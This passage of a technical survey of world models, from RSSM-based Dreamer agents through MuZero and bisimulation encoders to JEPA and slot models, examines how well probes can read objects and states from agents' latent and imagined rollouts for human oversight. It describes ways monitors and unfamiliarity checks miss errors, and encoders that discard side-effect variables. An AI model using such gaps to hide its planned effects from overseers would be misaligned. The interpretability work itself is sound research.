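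Hafner and colleagues argue that the model needs both a deterministic and a random part. A purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A model whose whole state is randomly sampled has trouble carrying information across many steps. For example, PlaNet needs that memory in the cartpole task, where the cart can leave the camera's view. In their experiments, both parts mattered on all six tasks, and the agent didn't learn without the random part.

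For each step of a recorded episode, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big],$$

averaged over draws of $z_t$ from the posterior. The first two terms reward latents from which decoders can recover the image and the reward $r_t$. (Some variants, such as the NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer that *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares with DreamerV3, drop the image term.) The third term is the KL divergence between posterior and prior. If both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, it equals

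$$\frac{\lVert \mu_q - \mu_p \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_q$ and $\mu_p$ are their means. Reducing it moves both distributions. The prior gets better at anticipating what the image will show, and the posterior stores less of what the prior could not anticipate.

The KL penalty in an RSSM applies only to information that the recurrent state failed to predict, whereas the plain VAE in the Atari benchmark is penalized for everything it stores about a ball. A ball on a steady course therefore adds little to the RSSM's KL loss. A small object that moves erratically is more at risk of being left out of the latent. According to *StarWM*, the model can learn to ignore unpredictable components that increase the KL loss more than they reduce the reconstruction loss.

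The KL term lets the two distributions differ, because PlaNet ignores any divergence below 3 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). In the Gaussian case above, the means can lie up to $\sqrt 6 \approx 2.4$ standard deviations apart without penalty. The term also covers only single steps, because in training every prediction starts from a $z$ that the encoder sampled using an image. Hafner and colleagues tried adding a loss on longer predictions. It helped some other models but slightly reduced the RSSM's performance, and the final PlaNet doesn't use it.

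In a rollout, $\hat z_t$ replaces $z_t$ as the input to $f$. To plan, PlaNet rolls out 1,000 action sequences of 12 steps, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and concentrates the search around the best 100. After ten rounds, it carries out the first action and plans again. Dreamer agents learn a policy instead. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains that DreamerV3 trains its policy, and the critic that estimates future rewards, entirely on imagined trajectories. A systematic error in the rollouts can therefore become part of the agent's behaviour.

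### Which part a probe reads

In PyTorch's implementation of DreamerV3, the policy and the prediction networks take both $h$ and $z$ as input. A probe can use $h$, $z$, or both, and the choice affects what its score means.

| Latent | Inputs to $h$ | Source of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Earlier images and actions | $h$ and the current image |
| Imagined, one step ahead | Earlier images and actions | $h$ alone |
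| Imagined, many steps ahead | Images up to the start, then imagined $z$ and actions | $h$ alone |

The first two rows have the same $h$. New images enter only through $z$, so $h_t$ contains nothing from the image at time $t$. A probe that reads the current position from $h_t$ therefore tests a one-step prediction, even on recorded episodes. A probe on $z_t$ may rely mainly on the current image. Information about an object that has left view has to come through $h$.

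In a rollout, $\hat z_t$ is a random draw that depends only on $h_t$, so it adds no information about the true future state $s_t$:

$$I(s_t; h_t, \hat z_t) = I(s_t; h_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. A probe fitted on encoded latents may have learned to rely on $z$ because that part has seen the image. Applied to a rollout, the same weights now read a sample from the model's own guess. The draw still matters to an overseer, because it selects the future that the rollout follows. If a ball might bounce left or right, $h_t$ can leave both possibilities open and $\hat z_t$ picks one. Anyone who wants to know what a plan assumes at that step needs to read both parts.

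### PlaNet's state diagnostic

An appendix to the PlaNet paper reports an early test on imagined latents. Hafner and colleagues froze the dynamics model of a trained agent and trained small neural networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and reward from its latents. They then ran the model open-loop, giving it a few images at the start and only actions after that. They concluded that the latents hold most of the information about the underlying system, and that the model predicts the system's state accurately beyond the planning horizon of 12 steps. The velocity result is the most interesting because the model has to combine several images to infer velocity. But the appendix gives no R² and no control such as an untrained model.

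The paper doesn't state whether the small networks were trained on encoded latents, which would make the diagnostic a transfer test, or on open-loop latents, which would make the networks refitted probes.

The code that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues released supports the first reading. It applies the same readout networks, which take $z$ and $h$ concatenated, to posterior, one-step prior and open-loop latents. The training routine computes losses from runs in which the model sees every image, and open-loop latents appear only in the evaluation. The loss in the paper also trains the reward predictor on posterior samples. If the released code produced the figure, the diagnostic was probably a transfer test.

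### Walls and objects out of view

In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) tested the RSSM's memory more thoroughly, though only on encoded latents. In their benchmark, Memory Maze, an agent with a first-person view moves through a randomly generated maze with coloured objects that stay in place. They trained DreamerV2's RSSM on 29,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps. They then froze the latents and trained a probe on $h$ and $z$ together to predict either the wall layout or each object's location relative to the agent. They scored the probe only on the second half of each episode, when the agent has had time to look around.

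They report squared errors for the objects. Dividing these by the error of a constant guess and subtracting the result from 1 gives an approximate R²:

| Input to the probe | Small maze, walls | Small maze, objects | Large maze, walls | Large maze, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | 80.8% | 0 | 78.3% | 0 |
| Current image only (VAE) | 84.1% | 0.28 | 78.7% | 0.13 |
| RSSM, standard training | 89.0% | 0.65 | 80.0% | 0.39 |
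| RSSM, memory carried over | 94.0% | 0.74 | 80.5% | 0.48 |
| Network trained on the labels | 99.7% | 0.99 | 88.5% | 0.86 |

Standard training clears the memory every 48 steps. Carrying it over between training batches instead improved the results in every column. In the small maze (9 by 9 cells), the better RSSM clearly retains information about walls and objects the agent can't currently see. In the large one (15 by 15), the probe recovers much of the information about where objects are but hardly any of the wall layout.

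The probe was an MLP with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, which might seem large enough to predict the maze layout without relying on what the RSSM had learned. Pasukonis and colleagues checked this with an untrained RSSM, on which the same probe barely beat the constant guess for walls. A linear probe did poorly, which isn't surprising, because the probe also receives the agent's true position and direction and has to combine them with the latent in a way that a weighted sum can't. Because the probe is given the agent's location, the scores measure how well the latent retains the maze layout and don't show that a probe could recover both the layout and the location from the latent alone.

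A good memory of the maze wouldn't guarantee that the prior uses it correctly. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Memory Maze example in which DreamerV3 returned to its starting position and predicted an incoherent future. A single example can't show how often this happens, or whether the model had lost its memory of the place or failed to retrieve it.

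### DreamerV3: Crafter and memory circuits

*Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, a student course project by Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa, probed DreamerV3 on Crafter, a survival game in which the player explores a large two-dimensional map and sees only the area nearby. They fitted ridge and MLP probes on 80% of 9,712 latents and tested them on the rest. At the later of two checkpoints, the ridge probe predicted the player's position from $z$ with an R² of 0.23, and the MLP probe with an R² of 0.24. Both probes scored slightly below zero when predicting position from $h$. Predictions of elapsed time had an R² of about zero from either $z$ or $h$.

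They conclude that the model fails to store representations of space and time that probes can consistently recover, but their procedure suggests a simpler explanation for the result on $h$. They describe passing "randomly sampled image vectors" through the model. If each image went in without the steps before it, $h$ had no history to record and would have been almost the same vector every time. A probe on a constant input can only predict the mean, which would explain why the position scores on $h$ were between −0.0003 and −0.005. Elapsed time would be equally hard to recover without a history. The time label is also unclear, since the paper calls it both elapsed time and an episode count, and an agent cannot know how many episodes came before.

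Nonaka and colleagues also suggest that $h$ holds spatial information in a nonlinear form, because the MLP improved its scores. But in their tables, the MLP does slightly worse than the ridge probe on $h$ for position at both checkpoints. An R² of 0.23 from $z$ is more credible, since a view of the map's edge, for example, would reveal something about position. The study doesn't test the memory of a DreamerV3 agent in normal play, which would require running whole episodes through the model in order and probing $h$ along the way.

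In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a paper from a NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of the agent's network that store memories and act on them. Some of the small subnetworks, or circuits, that Sobotka found kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. These circuits appeared early in training, and applying them as masks to undertrained models improved those models. Editing the circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of attempts on average.

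Unlike probes, such interventions give evidence that the agent uses what researchers have found. They give less evidence about the rest of the latent, because a circuit that is sufficient for the task can leave out every object the task doesn't involve. An overseer interested in those objects would still need a probe.

### Biased Dreams: where long rollouts go

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) compared RSSM rollouts with the simulator over 50 steps. They used four tasks, with five training runs each: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. An RSSM with continuous $z$ and one with the discrete $z$ of later Dreamers behaved similarly. They left out the other changes that came with DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, so the results apply to DreamerV3's type of latent more than to the full agent.

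Berger and colleagues added a state decoder to read the body's state from a latent, and trained it together with the world model. The decoder isn't strictly a probe, because its errors also trained the RSSM, which may have made physical state easier to read than it would be in an ordinary Dreamer. They acknowledge that the decoder shapes the latents and show that it had a negligible effect on the agent's performance, but the latents could still differ from an ordinary Dreamer's. Pasukonis and colleagues let an object-location loss train DreamerV2's RSSM in the same way. The agent's score hardly changed in the small maze (33.2 to 33.9) but rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in the next larger one, so the loss can evidently change what the model retains.

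They measured how unfamiliar a latent is by the disagreement among five extra networks trained to predict the next latent. Such networks tend to agree only where they have had plenty of training data. For each run, they selected the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, and ran ten rollouts from each. In these rollouts, the policy chose its actions from imagined latents, as it does when Dreamer trains. To get the true outcome, they replayed the same actions in the simulator from the same starting state.

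The error in body position grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but the disagreement did not. It stayed low after familiar starts, and after unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues also tested one-step predictions, each made from a freshly encoded latent. These stayed accurate after familiar starts. After unfamiliar starts, their error was large at first and shrank as new images corrected the latent. This pattern fits the training loss, which covers only single steps from encoded latents.

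They attribute the fall in disagreement to an attractor effect, in which rollouts drift towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps of the latents, with arrows showing the average movement in each area. A rollout from an unfamiliar start begins to follow the same path as most of the arrows. For comparison, they ran a model that predicts physical state directly, without images, on a similar cheetah task. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so the failure was easy to notice.

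Berger and colleagues caution that this part of the analysis is a qualitative observation, not a definitive finding. The maps show selected rollouts from the best run on each task and reduce a latent of 230 or more coordinates to two. A rollout could join most of the others on the map and still be unusual in directions the map leaves out. The measurements of error and disagreement don't depend on the maps, so the gap between error and disagreement is better established than the proposed explanation for it.

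### Overestimated rewards

Berger and colleagues tested reward predictions by running rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per training run. These rollouts predicted too much reward, while one-step reward predictions were accurate. The researchers suggest that the familiar regions are largely those of successful behaviour. A trained agent has collected many recordings of running and comparatively few of lying on its back, so a rollout that drifts towards familiar regions moves towards running.

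The comparison itself probably contributes to the gap. The policy chooses actions in response to the imagined body's movements, and the simulator then replays those actions regardless of how the real body moves. A walker can therefore fall over in the simulator even if the model's errors are small, which lowers its real reward. The rollout is still wrong about what those actions would lead to, but the overestimate may be less relevant to an agent that sees new images and can correct itself. Replaying actions from real episodes in both the model and the simulator would remove this asymmetry.

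The four tasks give reward for good movement at almost every step. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports that the overestimation also appears when rewards are rare. On AntMaze, a simulated navigation task, DreamerV3's imagined rewards were 50 times the real ones. This ratio may make the error seem larger than it is, because the real reward was close to zero and even a small imagined reward would be many times larger.

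### A familiar latent with the wrong state

An invented example shows what such an attractor would do to a probe. Suppose a walker leans over by 20°, far more than in most of its training data, and goes on leaning by 20° in reality. The predictor makes the imagined lean 20% smaller at every step. After ten steps the imagined lean is

$$20^\circ \times 0.8^{10} \approx 2^\circ.$$

A probe fitted on encoded latents correctly reads the 2° lean that the latent encodes. A check for unusual inputs raises no alarm, because walkers often lean by 2°. But the real walker is still at 20°, so the reading is off by 18° even though the probe and the check both worked as designed. The check would have raised an alarm at the first step, when the predicted lean was still 16°, but by the tenth step the predicted lean is small enough to pass.

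A probe refitted on tenth-step latents could hide this error, because the error is consistent. The probe would learn to multiply by about nine and would recover the 20°, as long as noise didn't obscure the signal. But the policy trains on a latent in which the walker is nearly upright, and the refitted probe would no longer show that.

In *Biased Dreams*, the errors probably come more from the predictor than from the decoder. The decoder was trained on encoded latents, so it might incorrectly decode imagined latents that differ from those. Low disagreement suggests that the difference is small, and the decoded images and states largely agree. Neither point is conclusive, since the image decoder was also trained on encoded latents and could fail in the same places. Probes fitted after training provide a cleaner test, and researchers have applied them to rollouts from DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and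 LeWorldModel.

A better alarm would compare the imagined latent with the encoded latent of the same moment. In the example, the encoder would receive an image of a walker at 20°, and the mismatch would be obvious. But this comparison needs the image from that moment, so it can't check a plan before the agent acts on it.

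## Models without pixel reconstruction: what happens to objects that do not affect reward

A decoder makes a world model represent every pixel, including those irrelevant to the task. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removes the decoder because large backgrounds can crowd out small objects. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose cameras mostly record things irrelevant to driving, such as cloud shapes and details of buildings. A model that reconstructs its input has to represent them all.

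Several families of models therefore have no decoder. The losses they use instead of reconstruction determine what stays in the latent state, and some of these losses don't penalize the model for dropping an object that doesn't affect reward.

### What replaces the decoder

MuZero, an agent that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns entirely from quantities related to reward. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three networks: an encoder, a predictor that also outputs a reward, and a network that outputs a policy and a value (the expected future reward). Training rolls the predictor out for $K$ steps along a recorded episode and minimises

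$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\ell^{v}(v^k, v^{\text{target}}_{t+k}) + \ell^{p}(\pi^k, \pi^{\text{target}}_{t+k})\big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{r}(r^k, r_{t+k}).$$

The policy target is the share of visits each action received in MuZero's tree search. The value target combines real rewards with the search's value estimate.

*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) points out that no term in MuZero's loss applies directly to the latents. An imagined latent can therefore differ from the encoded latent of the same moment, as long as it leads to the right reward, value and policy. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compared the two kinds of latent and found that they often diverge, according to *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024). A probe fitted on MuZero's encoded latents may therefore fail on imagined ones even when the model predicts reward, value and policy well.

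TD-MPC2 also learns reward and value, but its predictor must match the encoded latent of the next observation as well. To plan, it samples action sequences, rolls them out, and averages them with more weight on those that promise more reward. The matching term ties imagined latents to encoded ones, but it covers only what the encoder has kept. (A later section reports how well probes read TD-MPC2's rollouts.)

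Three recent versions of Dreamer keep the RSSM and the reward predictor but replace the image loss with a latent target. Each uses the embedding $e_t$, the encoder's summary of one image before the RSSM combines it with memory. In R2-Dreamer, a linear projection of $(h_t, z_t)$ has to match $e_t$ under the loss

$$\mathcal L_{BT} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch, between coordinate $i$ of the projection and coordinate $j$ of the embedding. The first sum makes matching coordinates agree, and the second discourages different coordinates from carrying the same information. NE-Dreamer, which Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, applies this loss to a prediction of the next image's embedding. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, predict the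 current embedding from the memory $h_t$ alone.

These latent targets don't involve reward, and they seem to account for most of Dreamer-CDP's performance. The model scored 16.2% in Crafter, close to DreamerV3's 14.5%. When Hauri and Zenke stopped the reward predictor from training the rest of the model, the score fell only to 12.7%. Without latent prediction, it fell to 3.2%. These latents could therefore retain information about an object that is irrelevant to reward, but only if the embedding includes that information.

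### Bisimulation and the vase

Bisimulation specifies exactly what a latent may leave out. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and lead to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Bisimulation metrics turn this yes-or-no relation into a distance. For a fixed policy,

$$d(s_1, s_2) = |r_1 - r_2| + \gamma\, W(P_1, P_2).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the immediate rewards, $\gamma < 1$ is the discount factor, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the distributions over next states. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn $P_1$ into $P_2$. The distance between states is $d$ itself, so the definition is recursive.

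Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the method of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, trains an encoder so that distances between latents equal $d$. For a random pair of recorded states $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$J = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2 .$$

The predictor $\hat P$ outputs a Gaussian over the next latent. The bars mean that this loss treats the latents inside $W_2$ as a fixed target. When two Gaussians have the same spread, $W_2$ is the distance between their means.

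Take an invented example. A cleaning robot earns reward for collecting dirt, and a vase stands on the left or right of a shelf, out of its way. The states $s_L$ and $s_R$ differ only in the vase. They give the same reward, and the robot and the dirt behave identically in both, so the next states also differ only in the vase. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states that differ only in this way. Then

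$$D \le 0 + \gamma D,$$

which is possible only if $D = 0$. An encoder that satisfies the metric exactly must therefore map $s_L$ and $s_R$ to the same latent. Any probe, however powerful, gives the same answer for both, so it is right half the time if left and right are equally common. Rollouts don't help, because the same latent and the same actions lead to the same imagined latents. If the robot breaks the vase and loses no reward, the broken and intact vases also have distance 0, unless the shards count as dirt.

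An object that affects reward only later still affects the metric. Suppose the robot may or may not be carrying a key, and after $n$ steps it reaches a locked door where having the key earns a reward of 1. If nothing else depends on the key, applying the definition $n$ times gives a distance of $d = \gamma^n$ between the states with and without it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.90 for a door ten steps away and 0.37 for one a hundred steps away. The latents for the two states must therefore stay distinct, but they move closer together as the delay grows.

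With a fixed policy, the metric can discard something the agent needs. If the key lies equally far to the left or to the right, a good policy fetches it equally fast either way and the rewards are identical, so the distance between the two states is 0. A stricter definition, which takes the largest difference over all actions, separates them because going left leads to reward in only one. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues found that maximum impractical with images, but they also used DBC's value function to train the encoder, which can restore such distinctions.

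### Why traces survive

The vase disappears completely only if the encoder satisfies the metric exactly, and DBC's loss pushes it there very weakly. Suppose the encoder initially stores the vase's position in one coordinate, so that $z_L$ and $z_R$ are a distance $\delta$ apart. A predictor trained on these latents learns that vases stay put, so its two predictions are also $\delta$ apart. The target distance is then $\gamma\delta$ instead of 0, and the loss for this pair is

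$$(\delta - \gamma\delta)^2 = (1-\gamma)^2\delta^2 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is a ten-thousandth of $\delta^2$, the loss that a target of zero would give. If the vase jumped to a random side at every step, the two predictions would agree, so the target would be zero and the loss would be the full $\delta^2$. DBC's loss is therefore least effective at erasing objects that stay still.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) supports this. It tested bisimulation encoders in a two-dimensional maze with five added noise dimensions. It reports that the practical loss does not guarantee the ideal grouping of states, and that using a predictive model causes the latents to capture noise that is correlated over time. A vase that never moves is an extreme case of such correlation.

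MuZero's loss doesn't penalize the encoder for representing the vase, and encoders can keep information without being trained to, as the untrained network on the Atari benchmark did. Imagined latents are more likely to lose this information, because nothing trains MuZero's predictor to preserve it. A probe could detect the vase in an encoded latent but not after a few imagined steps.

A failed probe therefore doesn't show whether the vase is missing from the latent or just hard to read. A more direct test is to render the same scene in a simulator with the vase on one side and then the other, and compare the latents. No probe can succeed if the latents are identical, but a better probe might if they differ consistently. Most of the available evidence comes from probes and decoders instead.

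### What MuZero's latents predict

He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, then compared predicted and true rewards over sequences of actions. Although MuZero is trained directly to predict reward, its predictions became less accurate as the policy being evaluated moved away from the one that had collected the data.

To see what else the latents hold, Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with an image decoder on two board games (9×9 Go and Gomoku) and three Atari games. They trained the decoder together with the agent, on encoded latents and on latents from rollouts of up to five steps, so the decoder's loss also shaped the latents. A MuZero trained only on reward, value and policy may keep less information about the image.

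The decoder drew the stones in Go and Gomoku accurately from encoded latents and in short rollouts, but the boards were blurry after 20 steps. In the Atari games, it drew small moving objects unreliably from the start. It blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and omitted the ball in Breakout even without a rollout. Errors grew with rollout length, especially beyond the five steps that training covers.

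The latent probably encodes the ball even though the decoded images leave it out. The Breakout agent with the decoder scored 359 on average, compared with 383 for an agent without one. Its policy and value networks get information about the game only through the latent, and the agent could hardly score that well if the latent didn't encode the ball's position. The ball is more likely missing for the reason given for the Atari encoders, which is that leaving out a tiny ball barely raises the pixel error. The published images are only examples, though, so they don't show how often the ball was missing.

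### Small objects in the newer Dreamers

Morihira and colleagues built a benchmark, DMC-Subtle, to test whether agents notice small objects. It shrinks the parts that matter to the task in five simulated control tasks. For example, the ball in a ball-and-cup task is a twelfth of its original size, and the target for a two-link arm is a third of its original size. R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2.

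It also did worse with random image shifts, a common safeguard against collapse in decoder-free models. These shifts teach a model to treat slightly displaced images as equivalent, which can make it encode a small object's position less precisely.

These results measure control, so they show that R2-Dreamer retained enough about the small objects to act on them, but not how precisely a probe could read the objects' positions. Each object was essential to its task, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens to a small object that doesn't affect reward.

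Bredis and colleagues examined the latents more directly by training agents on navigation tasks in three-dimensional rooms, freezing the latents, and then training a decoder that had no influence on the agent. Images decoded from NE-Dreamer's latents kept the relevant objects in place over time. With R2-Dreamer and the standard Dreamer, which learns by reconstruction, objects appeared in one frame and faded in later ones although the scene had not changed. The comparison shows only selected images, without scores, and a decoder trained on pixel error can omit an object that the latent still holds. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that reconstruction reliably preserves small objects.

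### Distractors in a JEPA world action model

The clearest numbers come from *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (October 2026). Its model, LeWAM, predicts both future latents and the robot's actions, without a decoder or a reward. It is trained on human demonstrations of six manipulation tasks, with added distractors that do not affect the task. In PushT, the distractors are a dot that follows a smooth curve and a bar that slides along the top edge. The other five tasks have two wobbling grey boxes, larger than the objects the robot handles.

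The comparison included LeWorldModel, a Dreamer-style RSSM, and RecWAM, which predicts the compressed image codes of a pretrained autoencoder together with actions. All four models had about 41 to 43 million trainable parameters, and each had five training runs. Ridge probes gave these R² values on held-out episodes, with negative scores set to zero:

| What the probe reads | Dreamer | RecWAM | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
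|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, PushT | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractors, Lift | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractors, Can | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractors, Square | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractors, ToolHang | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractors, Transport | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractors, mean | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Robot and task objects, mean | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

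The probe reads the robot and its objects as well from LeWAM's latents as from RecWAM's, so LeWAM's zeros for the distractors aren't due to a generally unreadable latent. Dreamer learned by reconstructing images that contained the boxes, yet the probe recovered them well only in Lift. A model trained by reconstruction can evidently leave out large objects too, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

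The probes were all linear, so their scores of zero don't prove that the information is gone. The positions read from LeWAM still correlated with the true distractor positions, at 0.16 in Lift and 0.20 in Can, which may be a faint trace of that information. Even with perfect rescaling, predictions with a correlation of 0.20 would reach an R² of only 0.04.

The imagined latents also seem to contain little information about the distractors. A decoder trained afterwards on the frozen model drew almost no distractors in PushT rollouts, though it put the T-shaped block in the right place with a blurred rotation. Because this decoder is nonlinear, it is less likely that the latents contained the distractors in a form that linear probes could not read. But the distractors, a dot and a thin bar, are small, so the decoder could also have left them out because doing so added little to its reconstruction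 error.

### What each level of H-JEPA keeps

An object can also disappear from the latents because the model can't predict it. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks up to four JEPAs, each with its own latents and each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. None of the levels uses reward or reconstruction. In one environment, an agent and a distractor, both shown as dots, move at the same speed through four rooms. The distractor moves smoothly but teleports to a random place about every 35 steps.

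One prediction covers 5 environment steps at level 1 and 40 at level 4. If teleports happen at random with that average rate, the chance of at least one during a prediction is

$$1 - e^{-5/35} \approx 0.13 \quad\text{at level 1,} \qquad 1 - e^{-40/35} \approx 0.68 \quad\text{at level 4.}$$

A higher level can therefore predict its own latents more accurately if they leave the distractor out.

The researchers trained two-layer MLP probes on frozen encoded latents at every level, with three training runs. The probes' error for the distractor rose with each higher level, while the agent's position stayed easy to read. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's location but lost the pose of its legs. High error from these MLP probes is better evidence of lost information than high error from LeWAM's linear probes. Each higher-level latent is also computed from a single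 latent of the level below, so it can't contain anything about the scene that the lower one lacks.

This pattern depends on how differently the parts of a scene move. It appeared where the fastest part changed at least three times as quickly as the slowest. In PushT, a cube-moving task and DROID (a collection of real robot videos), this ratio was at most 1.6 and the levels kept much the same information.

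Latent prediction can also discard the robot itself, as happened on DROID. Scenes differ between DROID episodes but stay the same within each one, so the background is the easiest thing to predict. Without an additional loss, the encoder kept the scene and dropped the moving arm, and planning failed completely. Training the model to infer the robot's action from two consecutive latents fixed this.

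So a latent-prediction loss may preserve a vase that never moves, because it is easy to predict, even though a reward-based loss gives the model no incentive to encode it. A distractor such as a person wandering about the room is harder to predict and may be missing from the higher-level latents. Level 1 might still contain the person, but an overseer could use it only for the near future, because only the higher-level latents cover the furthest part of the plan.

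### Better control and unread side effects

These models are designed to discard distractors, and there is good evidence that doing so helps. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with ten training runs per setting. A reconstruction-based agent generally did best with plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the alternatives when natural videos played in the background. In a driving simulator, DBC covered 179 metres on average before the episode ended, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies the same principle to a JEPA planner.

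In the driving experiment, the reward counts progress, steering and the force of collisions. A map of DBC's latents groups together scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether the obstacle is a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. The paper presents this as a success because the difference doesn't affect the reward, but an overseer would want to know whether the car is about to hit a wall or a vehicle with people inside.

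A side effect is a change that the reward doesn't count, so an ideal bisimulation encoder removes the variables needed to monitor side effects, and a better probe can't recover them. A second encoder could read the vase's current state from the camera image, but the planner's rollouts would still contain no prediction of what happens to the vase.

Discarded detail can also matter for later tasks. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* trained world models on exploration, without letting task rewards shape them, then tested the agents on tasks. With image inputs, DreamerV3 generally did better than the decoder-free R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer before any training on the task, but both were competitive after some training. R2-Dreamer also transferred well when it received joint positions instead of images.

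One remedy is to add a loss for the objects an overseer cares about, much as Pasukonis and colleagues trained DreamerV2's latents to hold object locations. This requires choosing the objects before training. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) uses a more general criterion, a form of bisimulation that keeps what the agent's actions can influence, regardless of reward. An encoder trained this way could ignore the clouds but not a vase within the robot's reach. This is closer to what an overseer needs, although the encoder could still drop a person whom the robot can't affect but who might walk into its path.

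## Slot models: reading each object from its own vector

Slot models divide the latent into several vectors, called slots, and training encourages each slot to represent one object. A vase could then have its own slot even if it doesn't affect the reward. An overseer could read the vase's position from that slot without having to separate the vase from the rest of the scene.

### Slot attention

Most of these models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An encoder first turns the image into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one per image region. The slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ start as random draws from a shared distribution. The model then computes how much of region $i$ goes to slot $j$:

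$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(k(x_i)^\top q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_{l} \exp\big(k(x_i)^\top q(s_l)/\sqrt{D}\big)},$$

where $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into $D$ dimensions. This softmax runs over the slots, so the shares of a region always add up to 1. One slot can gain a larger share only if others lose some, and in this sense the slots compete. If a region's scores for two slots are 2 and 0, for example, the slots get 88% and 12% of it.

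Each slot then receives an average of the regions, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network (a GRU) uses this average to update the slot:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i A_{ij}}, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j, u_j).$$

Here $v$ is another learned linear map. Locatello and colleagues repeat these steps three times per image. A slot that starts slightly closer to one object's features takes in more of them, which moves it closer still.

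The model is trained without object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a separate image with a mask, and the loss compares the combined images with the original. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six simple shapes, the masks matched the true objects with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 98.8. ARI measures how well two groupings of pixels agree, where about 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match.

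All slots share the same weights and starting distribution, so their order has no meaning. The vase may be in slot 2 for one image and slot 5 for the next.

### Predicting future slots

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021) introduced SAVi, which extends slot attention to video. For each frame, slot attention corrects the slots using the new image, and a predictor $g$ then produces the starting slots for the next frame:

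$$S_t = \mathrm{SlotAttention}(\tilde S_t, x_t), \qquad \tilde S_{t+1} = g(S_t).$$

A slot therefore tends to stay with its object. Researchers can also initialize the slots from hints such as bounding boxes, so they know from the start which slot belongs to which object.

SAVi's predictor uses only the current time step, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Object-Centric Learning for Videos* (2024) points out. Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SlotFormer*, instead freeze a trained slot encoder and train a transformer on the slots of several past frames. Each predicted slot is the previous one plus a learned change, which keeps the slots in order. The loss over a rollout of $H$ steps is

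$$\mathcal L_S = \frac{1}{HK} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert \hat s^{\,j}_{T+h} - s^{\,j}_{T+h} \rVert^2 .$$

During training, the transformer receives its own predictions as input, so its loss covers whole rollouts (usually ten steps), whereas the RSSM's loss covers single steps. A second loss applies to images decoded from the predicted slots. Wu and colleagues found that this second loss helps preserve colour and shape but has little effect on motion. Without it, a probe might still read an object's predicted position accurately but misread its colour.

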